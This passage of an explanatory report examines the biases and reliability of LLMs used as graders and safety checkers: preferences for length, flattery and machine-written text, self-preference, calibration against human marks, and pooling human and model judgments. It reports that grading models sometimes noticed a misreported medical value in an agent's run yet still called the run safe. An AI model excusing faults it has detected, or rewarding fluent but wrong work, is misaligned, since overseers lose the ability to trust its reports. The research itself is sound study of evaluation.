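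The agent's written reasoning didn't improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported medical values by 0.18, to 0.45. Ghafouri doesn't establish why, but an explanation might make a wrong figure seem right, as fluent prose might. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a model had called a run safe, the model noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record, but passed the run anyway. At least some misses therefore came from excusing a fault the model had noticed.

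Even a good grader raises mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Ghafouri estimates that if one run in 100 were faulty, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be correct.

### Do automated graders share people's taste for polish?

Automated graders seem to share several human biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports that they may reward fluent answers that contain factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, and treat an assertive tone as a sign of credibility, as Hosking's crowd workers seemed to.

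In other cases, the models' bias is stronger than people's. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, spending about 12 minutes on each pair. Ten of 12 grading models chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably improve their agreement with people, and their reasons could fit their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts.

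*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how verbose a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People apparently distinguished more between a long answer and a padded one. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with rewritten answers, three models acting as graders chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

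Models also tend to prefer text written by models. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between product descriptions written by people and by models. The models each chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed those results to test whether each model particularly favoured its own writing. Across products, research abstracts and film summaries, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from that text's general appeal to the five models. The margin of error runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on its business, but the data are public. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

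If models share a bias towards machine-written text, the retailer can't avoid it by using one company's model to write the memo and another's to grade it. That precaution would reduce only a model's bias towards its own text or text from its developer's other models.

The evidence for such favouritism is mixed. Mikhailov and colleagues found it in nine of 12 pairings between a grader and a related model, mainly in judgements of overall quality and naturalness. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost none in the marks for proofs. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and model-written feedback higher. This could reflect either favouritism or a general preference for machine-written text.

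Some apparent favouritism may reflect a lack of knowledge, because a model that gets a question wrong will often struggle to recognise a better answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by comparing how often models voted for their own wrong answers and for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On average, difficulty in judging these questions accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. A model that left the lease out of its own warehouse memo may also overlook the lease when grading a person's memo.

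Evaluators can correct some of these biases with a small sample of human marks. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that an automated grader's underlying score follows this pattern:

automated score = β × human score + γ × features such as length

An evaluator can estimate β and γ from the sample, then use them to predict how people would have graded the rest of the work. If the automated grader rewards length more than people do, γ for length will be positive and the correction will lower the marks of long answers.

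Correcting an automated grader against a sample of human marks can't remove a bias that the human graders share, because their marks are the target. The correction would move the automated grader's 8 for the fluent warehouse memo towards the experts' 6.4, not the 5.4 the memo deserves, unless the people who marked the sample had checked the memos against the leases.

### When combining people and models helps

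Two graders can correct each other only if their mistakes differ. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people and Sonnet made different mistakes fairly often. Both were right on 49.8 percent of items, only the people on another 12.7 percent, and only Sonnet on another 15.5 percent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0 percent of items, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone.

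Now suppose that, when exactly one of them is right, the person choosing between them picks correctly with probability *p*:

combined accuracy = 49.8 + 28.2 × p

With a coin toss, p is 0.5 and the combined accuracy is 63.9 percent, worse than Sonnet alone. Consulting people improves on Sonnet only if p is above about 0.55.

Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, even the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points less accuracy than the better source alone. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows which source will be better on a new task. But confidence was also a poor guide. When a right and a wrong answer from Sonnet were compared at random, its stated confidence was higher for the right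 one 73 percent of the time. For agreement within the groups of people, the figure was 64 percent.

Showing people the model's advice makes it even harder to benefit from combining their judgment with the model's. With Sonnet's answers on the screen, people were right and Sonnet wrong on about 7 percent of items, down from 12.7 percent. Even choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would then have given only about 72 percent accuracy. This is another reason for the expert to record her own mark before seeing the automated grader's.

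Adding more models contributes less variety in errors than adding people. Sonnet's errors correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's, while people's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's. In Ghafouri's study, combining all six models raised discrimination only to 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single model. None of the majority votes that Mikhailov and colleagues tried beat the best single model.

In Ghafouri's study, adding a different kind of check helped more. A simple program applied fixed rules, such as requiring the agent to look up a blood test before ordering a drug. The program caught 71 percent of the faults, a majority of the models caught 87 percent, and together they caught 97 percent. However, Ghafouri had selected the correct runs partly because they passed the program's rules, so the study can't show how many false alarms the program would raise in practice.

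Pooling worked better in Litvak's test, where it raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. Those systems wrote comments about specific faults, which are easier to verify than a mark alone. If only one of 11 systems points out that the memo omits the lease penalty, the expert can check the lease instead of deciding how far to trust that system. Checking the other comments also takes time, and if she doesn't have it, she again has to judge which ones sound convincing.
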